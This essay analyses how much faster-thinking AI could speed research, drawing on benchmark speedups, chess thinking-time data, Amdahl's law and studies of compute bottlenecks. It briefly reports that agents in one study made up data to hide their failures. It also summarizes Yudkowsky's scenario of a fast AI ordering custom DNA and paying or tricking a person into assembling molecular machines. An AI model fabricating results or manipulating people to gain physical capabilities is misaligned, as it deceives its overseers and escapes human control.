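GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and later models fail less often. With the same times and a success rate of 90 per cent, the two methods would give speedups of 2.6 and 3.2. But even a model that was always right and took no time would give a speedup of only 3.7 if someone still spent 109 minutes reviewing its work. A faster model would therefore barely raise the speedup, and a more reliable one would raise it mainly because people would check its work less. Review time limits the people who use the model, though, and N is meant to describe the model itself. Where software can check the work, for example by running a program's tests, the model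 can retry on its own. At a success rate of 39 per cent it would need about 2.6 attempts on average, which would reduce GPT-5's N from 90 to about 35.

Agents, which use software to carry out jobs in many steps, have shown smaller speedups. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents took 88.3 per cent less time, making them about 8.5 times faster. But they produced worse work and sometimes made up data to hide failures, so even 8.5 is too high for N, which requires equal quality.

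Programming suits models well because it consists of text and a computer can test the result. In Kryukov and Petrov's *Agents on Rails* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a common toolkit for building websites, three times each. It succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, with a median time of 5.4 minutes. N would be 11 if a developer needed an hour for such a task, and 44 if the developer needed half a working day.

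Agents have been slower than people at tasks that involve clicking through ordinary desktop programs. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found in *OSWorld-Human* that agents took tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few minutes, which makes N about 0.1. The agents repeatedly looked at a screenshot, chose an action and carried it out. Most of their time went on calls to a large model for planning and checking the results, whereas someone who knows the program clicks the right button without deliberating.

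The gap has been narrowing. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer set of computer tasks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 72.6 per cent of the time at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says Astra can do many everyday tasks "faster than you can". That may well be true of jobs such as filling in a long form from several documents, where a person spends much of the time reading. But 40 minutes is still a long time to operate a computer, and more than a quarter of the attempts failed.

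Long projects remain the hardest to assess, because models fail so many of them. The Remote Labor Index consists of paid freelance jobs that took people almost 29 hours on average. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 per cent of them to an acceptable standard, up from 17.9 per cent for Fable 5.1. The model's speed can't be meaningfully compared with a person's on the projects it failed. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 can work on an engineering problem for days and direct more than a thousand subagents, which are copies or smaller models working on parts of the job. Dividing the work this way can finish a project much sooner without any single train of thought running faster.

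### The speedup factor today

| Type of work | N | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a long document and writing a short reply | 130 to 400 | If the reply is as good as a careful reader's |
| Professional documents | 90 | The 39 per cent of GPT-5's results that matched or beat an expert's |
| The same documents, with automatic checking and retries | 35 | If software could recognize a good result |
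| Website programming | 11 to 44 | If a developer needs between one and four hours |
| Mixed office work by agents | below 8.5 | Agents' work was worse than people's |
| Desktop programs | about 0.1 | Agents of 2025; newer ones are faster |

For professional work that a model can do to a human standard, the evidence supports an N of roughly 10 to 100. The office and desktop figures come from 2025 and are probably too low for the best current agents. The figure of 90 could be too high or too low, because newer models succeed more often but many of them think for longer. Fable 5.2 spends an average of 41.5 minutes on each task in the Intelligence Index. A model that spent that long on a job that takes a professional 404 minutes would have an N of only about 10.

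Faster hardware could raise these numbers. If writing tokens took up all of GPT-5's four and a half minutes, a 14-fold increase in speed would raise its N from 90 to about 1,260. This is the most favourable combination of the figures above, and a million is still about 800 times higher.

To write a million times faster than a person speaks, a model would have to produce 3.3 million tokens a second, or one every 0.3 microseconds. A single exchange of results among a large group of chips takes five times as long, and today's large models need many exchanges for each token. A model could avoid this limit by producing many tokens in each pass, as diffusion models do, or by using far fewer tokens for the same thought. Neither method has yet made a leading model even a thousand times faster than a professional at the same work.

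## Whether speed can make up for quality of thought

Premise 3 is that faster minds would bring correspondingly faster progress. The oldest objection is that speeding up a mind doesn't make it a better one. A mind that makes poor plans may only make more of them if it runs a million times faster.

### Fast dogs and fast insects

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge described a sped-up dog that gains no human insight in a thousand years. He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. Chislenko made the same point about software, using the example of very fast insects. Going further would take better designs, which he expected slow humans would have to produce or some automatic process would have to evolve.

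The AI researcher Toby Walsh later used the dog example to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) argues that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess, and that human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training. The second point is weaker against a fast mind, which could get through years of reading and practice in days. Walsh did expect machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, and denied only that runaway growth would follow.

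In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objected that nobody has done the experiment. He pointed out that people have taught animals some basic arithmetic, and thought that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess. He answered the objection that dogs lack the brain structures for language by saying that some people have nearly normal abilities despite missing most of their brain. But those people started with human brains, so their cases are weak evidence about dogs.

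In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) proposed training twenty poodles to press a paw in response to coloured lights, following the simple rules of a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program by reading and writing symbols on a tape. The poodles would then be uploaded and run very fast, with a program for general intelligence written on the tape. If one got bored and made a mistake, the others would outvote it. Together the poodles could in principle do anything a genius can, though none of them would understand any of it.

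The program supplies all the intelligence here, and the dogs are only the hardware. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the limits of computation, similarly says that if an ant had billions of years and galaxies of notebooks, any understanding would be in the notebooks. The kennel would also be extremely slow. If each poodle normally follows one instruction a second and is sped up a million times, the kennel carries out a million instructions a second. Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain. Even if one instruction did the work of one operation, the kennel would take about 32 years to produce one second of human-level thought.

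### A human with a thousand years

The usual reply to Walsh is that the argument for fast minds starts from human ability, not a dog's. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the possibility of brain emulation undermines the fast-dog argument. Unlike a dog, an emulated person could write things down, prove theorems and build on earlier results for a thousand years.

Bostrom and Yampolskiy also give a reason from the theory of computation for treating human ability as special, which is that a person with enough paper, time and patience can carry out any program that a computer can. But someone who can follow a program may still be unable to invent it, and the poodles could follow one too. Hanson gave a better reason in 1998, when he argued that a mind capable of abstract thought can understand much cleverer minds at least in general terms, if perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he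 had no decisive argument against this, though his intuition was still that superhuman minds would be beyond our understanding.

Understanding an idea that someone explains is easier than having the idea in the first place. Suppose each hour of work on a problem has an independent chance *p* of solving it. The chance of success within *n* hours is then

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A thinker's chance of solving a problem depends on *p*, the probability of success in each hour of thought. If *p* is one in a thousand, the thinker has a 63 per cent chance of success within a thousand hours. If *p* is one in a billion, the chance is less than 1 per cent even after a thousand years of nonstop thought. If every solution needs a concept that the thinker lacks, *p* is zero until the thinker acquires it.

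Extra time is most useful for tasks such as checking a long proof, searching a program for a mistake or practising mental arithmetic, where the thinker already knows what a solution would look like and how to try for one. Even then, the number of possibilities to search can grow faster than any speedup. Each extra letter in a password multiplies the possibilities by 26, so a mind that tries every combination a million times faster can crack a password only about four letters longer in the same time. Walsh made this argument about hard problems in general.

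*Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that real problems rarely require an exhaustive search or a perfect answer. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a famously hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. They did this with better methods, which no amount of speed would have replaced. A fast mind would have more time to look for such methods, but it would still have to be able to think of them.

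Some problems in the history of mathematics stayed unsolved because a concept was missing. The ancient Greeks looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass. No such method exists, but proving this required algebra that the Greeks didn't have. Pierre Wantzel published the proof in 1837. A Greek geometer with two thousand years to think might have invented the algebra, or might have spent the time on failed constructions. Many people eventually developed it, most of them while working on other problems.

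AI has now solved some problems that had defeated specialists for decades. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, as *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that month in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* The problem asks whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself, leaving aside trivial cases. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a transformation that doesn't. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. Such a model is clearly more than a weak mind run fast. But we can't tell from the proof alone whether the model had a better idea than earlier mathematicians or tried far more constructions than they could.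 To separate speed from quality, we would need to know how many attempts it made and how long they took.

### Thinking time in chess

In chess we can hold the quality of a player fixed and change only the time. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64.

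In a 2018 blog post, Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, noted that the ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. Each doubling of computing power therefore came with roughly the same gain in rating. But the programs' methods also improved, so the gains can't be attributed to speed alone.

A test on a chess forum, *Doubling of time control*, separates speed from quality of thought. The program Komodo 9.3 played matches of 3,000 games against itself, with one side getting twice as much time as the other.

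| Thinking time | Rating above the starting level | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 144 | 144 |
| 4 times | 277 | 133 |
| 8 times | 389 | 112 |
| 16 times | 490 | 101 |
| 32 times | 583 | 93 |
| 64 times | 656 | 73 |
| 128 times | 715 | 59 |
| 256 times | 766 | 51 |

When the chess engine Komodo played a copy of itself with half the thinking time, it scored about 70 per cent at the first doubling and 57 per cent at the eighth. In *Doubling of time control*, a forum member fitted a curve to these results that levels off at a total gain of about 863 Elo points. A millionfold speedup is about 20 doublings, so by this curve the last 12 together would add less than 100 points. The fit is rough, and another member later warned that the gain from a doubling depends on the openings and opponents. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*,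 put the gain per doubling at about 70 points in the past and almost nothing for today's top programs.

Part of the reason is that chess play can't get better than perfect. As both sides approach that limit, more games end in draws and extra time helps less. Research has no obvious limit of this kind, so extra thinking may keep helping for longer in research than it does in chess.

A gain that looks small in Elo points can also be large in practice. Every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds by ten, so if each doubling added 70 points, 20 doublings would add 1,400 points and raise even odds to about 3,000 to one. Walsh himself remarked that how fast intelligence seems to grow depends on the scale used to measure it.

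Chess programs also let us measure how much extra speed is needed to make up for lower quality. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements on the leading program Stockfish, compares version 14 with the better version 17. In short games, version 14 needed about 6 times as much time as version 17 to play equally well. When version 17 had six times as long to think, version 14 needed about 16 times as much time as version 17. Speed could make up for the worse program, but the speedup required grew as the better program got more time.

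*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured a similar trade-off in Hex, a simpler board game. A program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much during play to reach the same strength. As any one trained program was given more time to think, its strength followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Longer thinking could therefore replace some training, but only until the curve levelled off.

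### Thinking time in reasoning models

Language models that reason before answering have a similar curve. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra at different effort settings, increasing the time per task from about 3 minutes to about 7 added 9 points to the score, while increasing it from about 9 minutes to about 19 added only 2. These scores are averages, so the curve could be flat because most tasks are already solved or out of reach, while longer thinking still helps on a few hard ones.

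Thinking for longer can even make answers worse. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested three small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Making a model continue after it would normally have stopped could lower its accuracy. Once a model has found the right answer, more thinking can change the result only by replacing that answer with a wrong one.

On long jobs, though, a small gain in accuracy can make a large difference. Suppose a job fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job. At 99.9 per cent, it has an even chance of finishing a 693-step job. Extra thinking that adds less than one percentage point on single questions could then let the model finish jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

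### One long chain or many short ones

An operator can use the same number of tokens on one long chain of reasoning or on many short attempts, taking the most common or the best answer from the attempts. The short attempts can run at the same time, so they finish sooner. If they worked as well as the long chain, serial speed would matter much less, because anyone with enough slow machines could match a fast one.

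On some problems, many people who each think briefly can't do as well as one person who thinks for longer. Imagine a treasure hunt with 20 clues, each of which says whether to go left or right to find the next. One person can follow all 20 in order. People with time for only one step each would have to guess the final hiding place from about a million possibilities. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that one long chain of thought can be worth exponentially many short ones.

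Two experiments that compared methods using the same total number of tokens also favour a long chain of reasoning over a majority vote. *L1* (2025) describes models trained to control how long they reason. A majority vote among several attempts was almost always worse than longer reasoning, although voting did improve results by more than 10 per cent in some cases. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on tasks with many consecutive steps. At each turn, Google's Gemma 3 gave many answers without reasoning, using as many tokens in total as one reasoned answer, and a majority vote chose among them. Voting helped only slightly, while reasoning brought large gains.

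Other results suggest the opposite. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, dividing 16,000 tokens among independent chains of reasoning gave about 22 per cent more accuracy than repeatedly telling the model to extend a single chain. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that generating many quick answers and selecting the best one beat a single full chain of reasoning and took much less time.

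These findings may differ partly because the L1 models had learned to make use of extra length, whereas the models told to keep thinking had already reached an answer. The type of problem matters too. Voting suits mathematics questions with short answers, because correct attempts agree with one another, but it can't replace a step that depends on the one before it. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) treats the two methods as complementary, since a longer chain lets a model reflect and backtrack.

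A long chain of reasoning can also get stuck on its own mistakes. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes continuing one line of reasoning from writing several complete solutions one after another, with the earlier ones in view. It cites a 2023 claim that language models could not correct their previous solutions, which would make a series of solutions worse than independent ones. A fast mind working alone could have the same problem if it kept returning to one bad idea.

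### Fast minds and large teams

In 1998, Max More granted that one AI might think much faster than one human, but argued that people could do as well by dividing the work among a community. *Superintelligence 5* partly supports this view, describing collective superintelligence as especially good at tasks that people can break into pieces and do in parallel.

More's claim fails when even a small part of the work has to happen in order. If a tenth of a 1,000-hour job cannot be divided, a thousand people need 100 hours for that tenth and about one more hour for the rest. A mind at N = 1,000 finishes the whole job in one hour. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) applies the same arithmetic to algorithms. If a tenth of an algorithm's processes cannot be sped up, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Delays outside a fast mind would limit it in the same way.

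Some thinking can be split into parallel work very effectively. *Useful data* reports that Stockfish gained 179 rating points from running eight threads (parallel streams of computation) and 218 from having eight times as long to think, so the threads achieved about 82 per cent of the gain from extra time. But these threads share one memory and can read each other's results almost instantly. People have to write papers and hold meetings, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team, from 45 in a team of ten to 499,500 in a team of 1,000.

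If every member of the team were a copy of the same mind, one fast mind would be at least as good. It could do the copies' tasks in turn and finish in the same total time, provided it could keep track of them all, and it would be faster on work that has to be done in order. But members of a human community know different things and make different mistakes, so they can correct one another in ways that copies can't. They are also more likely to have the ideas a problem needs. Suppose a problem needs a concept that only one mathematician in a hundred would think of. A hundred mathematicians chosen at random have a 63 per cent chance of including such a person. A single mathematician has a 1 per cent chance of being that person, and a hundred copies of that mathematician would do no better. Speeding up a single mathematician helps only if longer thought would eventually lead to the concept.

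A fast mind could partly make up for this by reading widely and starting from different assumptions. Its owners could also run several minds with different training. How much either would help is uncertain, since a person who tries to think like someone else still has their own habits of thought.

More predicted that a few very fast minds would make little difference to the world, and that millions working together would bring swift improvements without a radical break. For work that divides easily, the numbers support the first prediction. A mind at N = 1,000 that never rests does as much thinking in a year as about 4,400 full-time researchers, and the world already has roughly nine million. At N = 1,000,000 it would match about 4.4 million, increasing the total by almost half. Extra researchers can't substitute for speed on a problem that one person must think through from beginning to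 end. If such a problem takes a person ten years of full-time work, or about 20,000 hours, a mind of the same quality at N = 1,000 would finish it in 20 hours.

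## What faster thinking still has to wait for

A mind that thinks N times faster can finish a project N times faster only if the project consists entirely of thinking. Most research also requires experiments, equipment, money and other people, and none of these speed up just because the researcher thinks faster. This objection to premise 3 applies even to a mind with excellent ideas.

### Amdahl's law

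Suppose a project takes people a total time *T*. They spend a share *p* of that time thinking and the rest, 1 − *p*, waiting for things that thought can't hurry. A mind that thinks N times faster needs only *pT*/N for the thinking, but the waiting still takes (1 − *p*)*T*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speedup of the whole project:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/N)

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, and engineers call the formula Amdahl's law. A ten-year project with *p* = 0.9 has nine years of thought and one year of waiting. At N = 10 the thinking takes about eleven months, so the project takes 1.9 years and *S* is about 5. At N = 1,000,000 the thinking takes less than five minutes, but the project still takes a year and *S* is only 10.

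| Share of time spent thinking | *S* at N = 10 | *S* at N = 1,000 | *S* at N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

If thinking became a million times faster, a ten-year project could go half a million times faster only if it included no more than about five minutes of waiting. Pure mathematics might come close to that, but almost nothing that involves the physical world would. Premise 3 therefore fails if "correspondingly faster progress" means progress N times as fast. But even a tenfold speedup would fit a century of progress into a decade, so the law alone doesn't show that the effects would be small.

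The share *p* includes only thinking that holds up the project. If a chemist plans the next experiment while the current one runs, planning faster saves no time. Many scientists work this way, so *p* can be well below the share of their day they spend thinking.

### More's list and Kelly's "thinkism"

Max More wrote in 1998 that a very fast mind would have to wait for money and the cooperation of companies, as well as for experiments and slower collaborators. He expected such a mind to speed up the economy around it somewhat, but to work mostly at the pace of the organizations it dealt with. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work around the machines. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", though he thought physical change could come quickly if advanced nanotechnology and robots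 already existed.

In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticized the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem without further work in the world, which he called "thinkism." He argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer models can run fast, but someone has to check them against real cells, which live at their own pace. Kelly therefore expected "not much" to happen the day after a machine surpassed human intelligence, though he hoped discovery would speed up significantly in the longer run.

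Even short delays are long for a fast mind.

| Event | Outside time | As the mind counts it, N = 1,000 | As the mind counts it, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast-growing bacterium divides | 20 minutes | 2 weeks | 38 years |
| A courier delivers a parcel | 2 days | 5.5 years | 5,500 years |
| Regulators approve a vaccine in an emergency | 9 months | 750 years | 750,000 years |

More and Kelly treated these delays as obstacles, but a mind could also think while it waits. Whether that helps depends on how many later delays the thinking can prevent.

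### Fewer and better experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, begins with inventions that came long after people had the means to make them. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight carrying people was in 1783. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze calculator with about 30 gears that showed the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets. Nobody is known to have built anything as complex for another 1,400 years. If a missing idea caused such delays, a fast mind could have saved centuries without doing one new experiment. These examples don't quite establish that ideas were what was missing, because a society may also lack the money or the motive to use an idea. But they count against Kelly's suggestion that thinking may be only a small part of science.

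*Think Twice* lists four ways to get results sooner: run each experiment faster, get more from it, run many at once, and choose better ones. A puzzle shows how much the last three can achieve. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 chemicals is poisonous to a bacterium, and a test of any sample takes a day. Testing the chemicals one after another could take 999 days. A better method is to number them, write each number as ten binary digits, and make ten mixtures. The first contains every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. If all ten tests run at the same time, the results give the poisonous chemical's number in binary after one day.

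A test with two possible results can at best halve the number of suspects, so a researcher who starts with no information about the chemicals needs ten tests to be sure of finding the poisonous one, however intelligent they are. Thinking reduced the time from 999 days to one, but removing the last day would take prior knowledge, such as a theory that predicted which chemical was poisonous, and that theory would itself rest on earlier experiments.

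Simulation also depends on measurements. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts protein shapes that once took laboratories months or years to determine. It learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had already measured. A model like this can save a great deal of waiting, but mainly on questions similar to those experimenters have already answered. Some systems are also hard to predict far ahead because tiny differences in their starting conditions grow exponentially. Predicting them a little further ahead takes much more precise measurements, which someone has to make however fast a mind thinks.

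The most general reply to Amdahl's law is that *p* need not stay fixed. People divide their time between thinking and experiments in a way that suits human thinking speeds. If thinking became a thousand times quicker, it would be worth spending years of thought to avoid one week in the laboratory. Suppose better planning cuts the waiting by a factor *m*. The formula becomes

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*)/*m* + *p*/N)

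In the ten-year project with one year of waiting, an *m* of 5 would raise the maximum speedup from 10 to 50. For a very fast mind, raising *m* shortens the project far more than raising N does. A mind with N = 1,000 and *m* = 2 would finish in about half the time of one with N = 1,000,000 and *m* = 1.

*Think Twice* cites the Second World War as evidence that *m* can rise. Within six years, engineers developed jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, although cells and chemical reactions took as long as ever. The essay estimates that innovation ran three to four times faster than before the war, but calls the figure subjective. Some of the wartime projects had begun before the war. The example also supports More, because much of the speed came from governments supplying money, factories and thousands of researchers. A mind without such backing would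 first have to persuade people to provide it.

### Small machines

A fast mind could also use faster tools. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson gave fast emulations small robot bodies, because small things can move more quickly. Among limbs of the same shape and material, the natural rate of springing back and forth is inversely proportional to length, so a limb a thousand times shorter springs a thousand times as often. An emulation at N = 1,000 would find a body just under 2 millimetres tall about as responsive as a person finds their own. At N = 1,000,000, a matching body would be about as long as a bacterium.

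Small laboratories have some of the same advantage. The time a molecule takes to spread through still water grows with the square of the distance, so chemicals mix in about a hundredth the time in a vessel a tenth as wide. But bacteria don't divide sooner in a small dish, and a reaction limited by its own chemistry takes as long in a droplet as in a bucket. Small bodies also can't do heavy work quickly unless there are enormous numbers of them. And people would first have to build these machines with today's slow tools.

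### One week to molecular tools

*Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a way past that last obstacle. In its scenario, a fast mind becomes able to predict how proteins fold. It designs a set of proteins and emails their DNA sequences to laboratories that make such things to order. It then pays or tricks someone to get the contents of the parcels mixed. The proteins assemble into a primitive machine that follows instructions, perhaps sent as sound from a loudspeaker next to the beaker. This machine builds better ones, which eventually build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky expected the mind to have fast tools in about a week, after which most of the waiting described by Amdahl's law would disappear.

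Kelly quoted a version of this plan, in which the parcels arrive within two days, as his main example of thinkism. Delivery is the least doubtful part of the plan. Companies do sell made-to-order DNA, and even a month's wait for it would hardly matter to anyone outside.

The scenario depends most on the design step. The mind has to know, before testing anything, that a mixture of new proteins will work together as a controllable machine. If the first mixture fails, the mind has to work out why, order more proteins and wait again. At one week per attempt, a design that works on the fiftieth attempt takes nearly a year at any value of N. Ordering many versions at once helps if one of them might work, but not if each new version depends on what went wrong with the last.

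AlphaFold has made part of this step look easier than it did in 2008. Yudkowsky was right that computation could largely solve the problem of predicting a protein's shape. But the parts of a molecular machine must also find one another, move and respond to signals in a crowded liquid, and a designer can't tell from a list of shapes whether they will. The primitive machine must then build its successor correctly, and the designer faces the same uncertainty at each stage.

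Yudkowsky presented the plan as only the best one he could think of. A mind with about 19,000 years to consider the problem might find a better route, and if one route were blocked, it could try another, so refuting one plan does not refute them all. However, any fast route to new physical tools requires predicting how something untested will behave. How many attempts that takes is an empirical question, and in biology and engineering it has usually taken more than one.

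### AI research, where the experiments run on chips

The waiting is easiest to measure in AI research, because most of its experiments are computations. A fast AI doing this research would still need chips to train and test new models, and its own thinking would use chips that could otherwise run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies several possible bottlenecks in this work, including human labour and the computing power for experiments.

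In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, a company with a fixed number of chips can keep increasing its research effort by adding thinking. If σ is below 1, effort approaches a ceiling however much thinking the company adds. At σ = 0, chips and thinking are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how research computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their simpler model gave σ = 2.58. Their other model, which accounted for realistic experiments becoming more expensive as the best AI systems grow, gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory,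 but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Suppose thinking increases a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, and the two inputs have equal weight in the formula. Research effort would then rise about 330-fold if σ = 2.58, and not at all if σ = 0.

Both results come from the same spending records. The price of a calculation fell, and the companies bought far more computing per employee, as if they were replacing people with chips. But the price of an experiment on a model near the size of the largest ones rose faster than wages. The companies kept spending a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't do without such experiments.

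The data can't settle which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct record of research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also insecure, because it fell to 0.89, below the dividing line at 1, when they calculated computing prices differently.

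What faster thinking has to wait for depends largely on whether small experiments predict what happens at full size. If a researcher can test an idea on a model a thousand times smaller than the best ones, the computing for one full-sized run is enough for a thousand tests. Better thinking could help by producing more reliable ways to extrapolate from small models. It would help much less with effects that appear only in the largest models.

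Tasks that still need people also set a ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most research that a fixed number of people could achieve with unlimited computing power. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the ceiling is

1 / (1 − α)<sup>1/(1 − σ)</sup>

times what the people could do alone. Here σ is below 1 and describes how well one research task can stand in for another. When AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling is 10 at σ = 0, as in Amdahl's law, and 100 at σ = 0.5. People can leave the automated tasks and concentrate on the rest, which is one way that reorganizing work helps. Automating 99 per cent would raise the two ceilings to 100 and 10,000, so the last few human tasks matter a great deal.

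### How much computing better judgement saves

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something close to *m*. It gave AI models and human experts eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data or adjusting an existing model. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran the experiments on a single H100 chip. An attempt ended after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first. The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and at least two attempted each problem. For each problem, the study compared how much computing each model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score.

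Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of a recent change in pace.

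Suppose an expert's attempt uses all 120 hours, including the full 40 hours of computing, and no other work happens during the computing. If thinking and coding took no time, the attempt would still last 40 hours, a speedup of 3. If better judgement also made the experiments 2.3 times as efficient, the attempt would last about 17 hours, more than doubling the speedup to almost 7.

The closest test of extra thinking by itself, rather than of a better model, used the older Claude Opus 5.0. Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep thinking while each experiment ran, as a fast mind could do while waiting, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model became 1.38 times as efficient as it was at its ordinary maximum effort, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero. The extra thinking also raised the total cost by 53 per cent.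 The model did work differently, often writing down numerical predictions before an experiment and deciding in advance what result would make it stop.

A researcher who could predict every result correctly wouldn't need experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test, given a description of each one and the results that came before it. They compared each model's error with the error from guessing that the last score would repeat, and with the error that even a perfect predictor would make because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different scores. By their fitted trend, models have closed about half the gap between those two errors, and would close 90 per cent of it by October 2030 if the trend continued.

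These problems suited the models in some ways, because scoring usually took under ten minutes and every participant could see a reliable measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid that measure in four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether an improvement was real, whereas the strongest experts measured the random variation first. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no model submission that relied on a wholly new kind of component, but no human submission did either, so this is weak evidence about whether people would have been more inventive.

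Choosing what to study is a separate skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Nobody carried out the proposals to see whether the researchers were right. Still, a mind that chooses poor projects wastes the experiments it runs on them, however efficiently it runs them.

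### What sets the pace in medicine

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei gave the most detailed estimate of how waiting would limit progress outside computing. He imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He predicted that they would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. By Amdahl's law, this speedup of about 10 would mean that about a tenth of the time biology now takes is waiting that nobody can remove.

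Amodei reached the figure by asking what had delayed the most important discoveries. He estimates that about one such discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of researchers make many of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or the number of experiments. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. These cases are better evidence for the argument in *Think Twice* than balloons are, because the people involved were already trying to find such tools. But Amodei chose these successes himself, and he doesn't count the discoveries that had to wait for data.

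Amodei was very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. These views are consistent because latency and throughput have different limits. Suppose a cure needs five rounds of experiments, each taking a year and depending on the last. No mind can finish it in less than five years. But laboratories can work on a thousand such cures during the same five years if they have enough space, equipment and staff. Many fast minds could therefore achieve very little in the first year and a great deal by the fifth.

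Clinical trials are the best-known delay. Amodei argued that many of them are slow because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so tripling the effect cuts the number to about a ninth. Regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thought two months would have been enough. But a larger effect doesn't always appear sooner. A trial of an anti-ageing drug might take decades unless researchers find an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that reliably predicts how long people will live.

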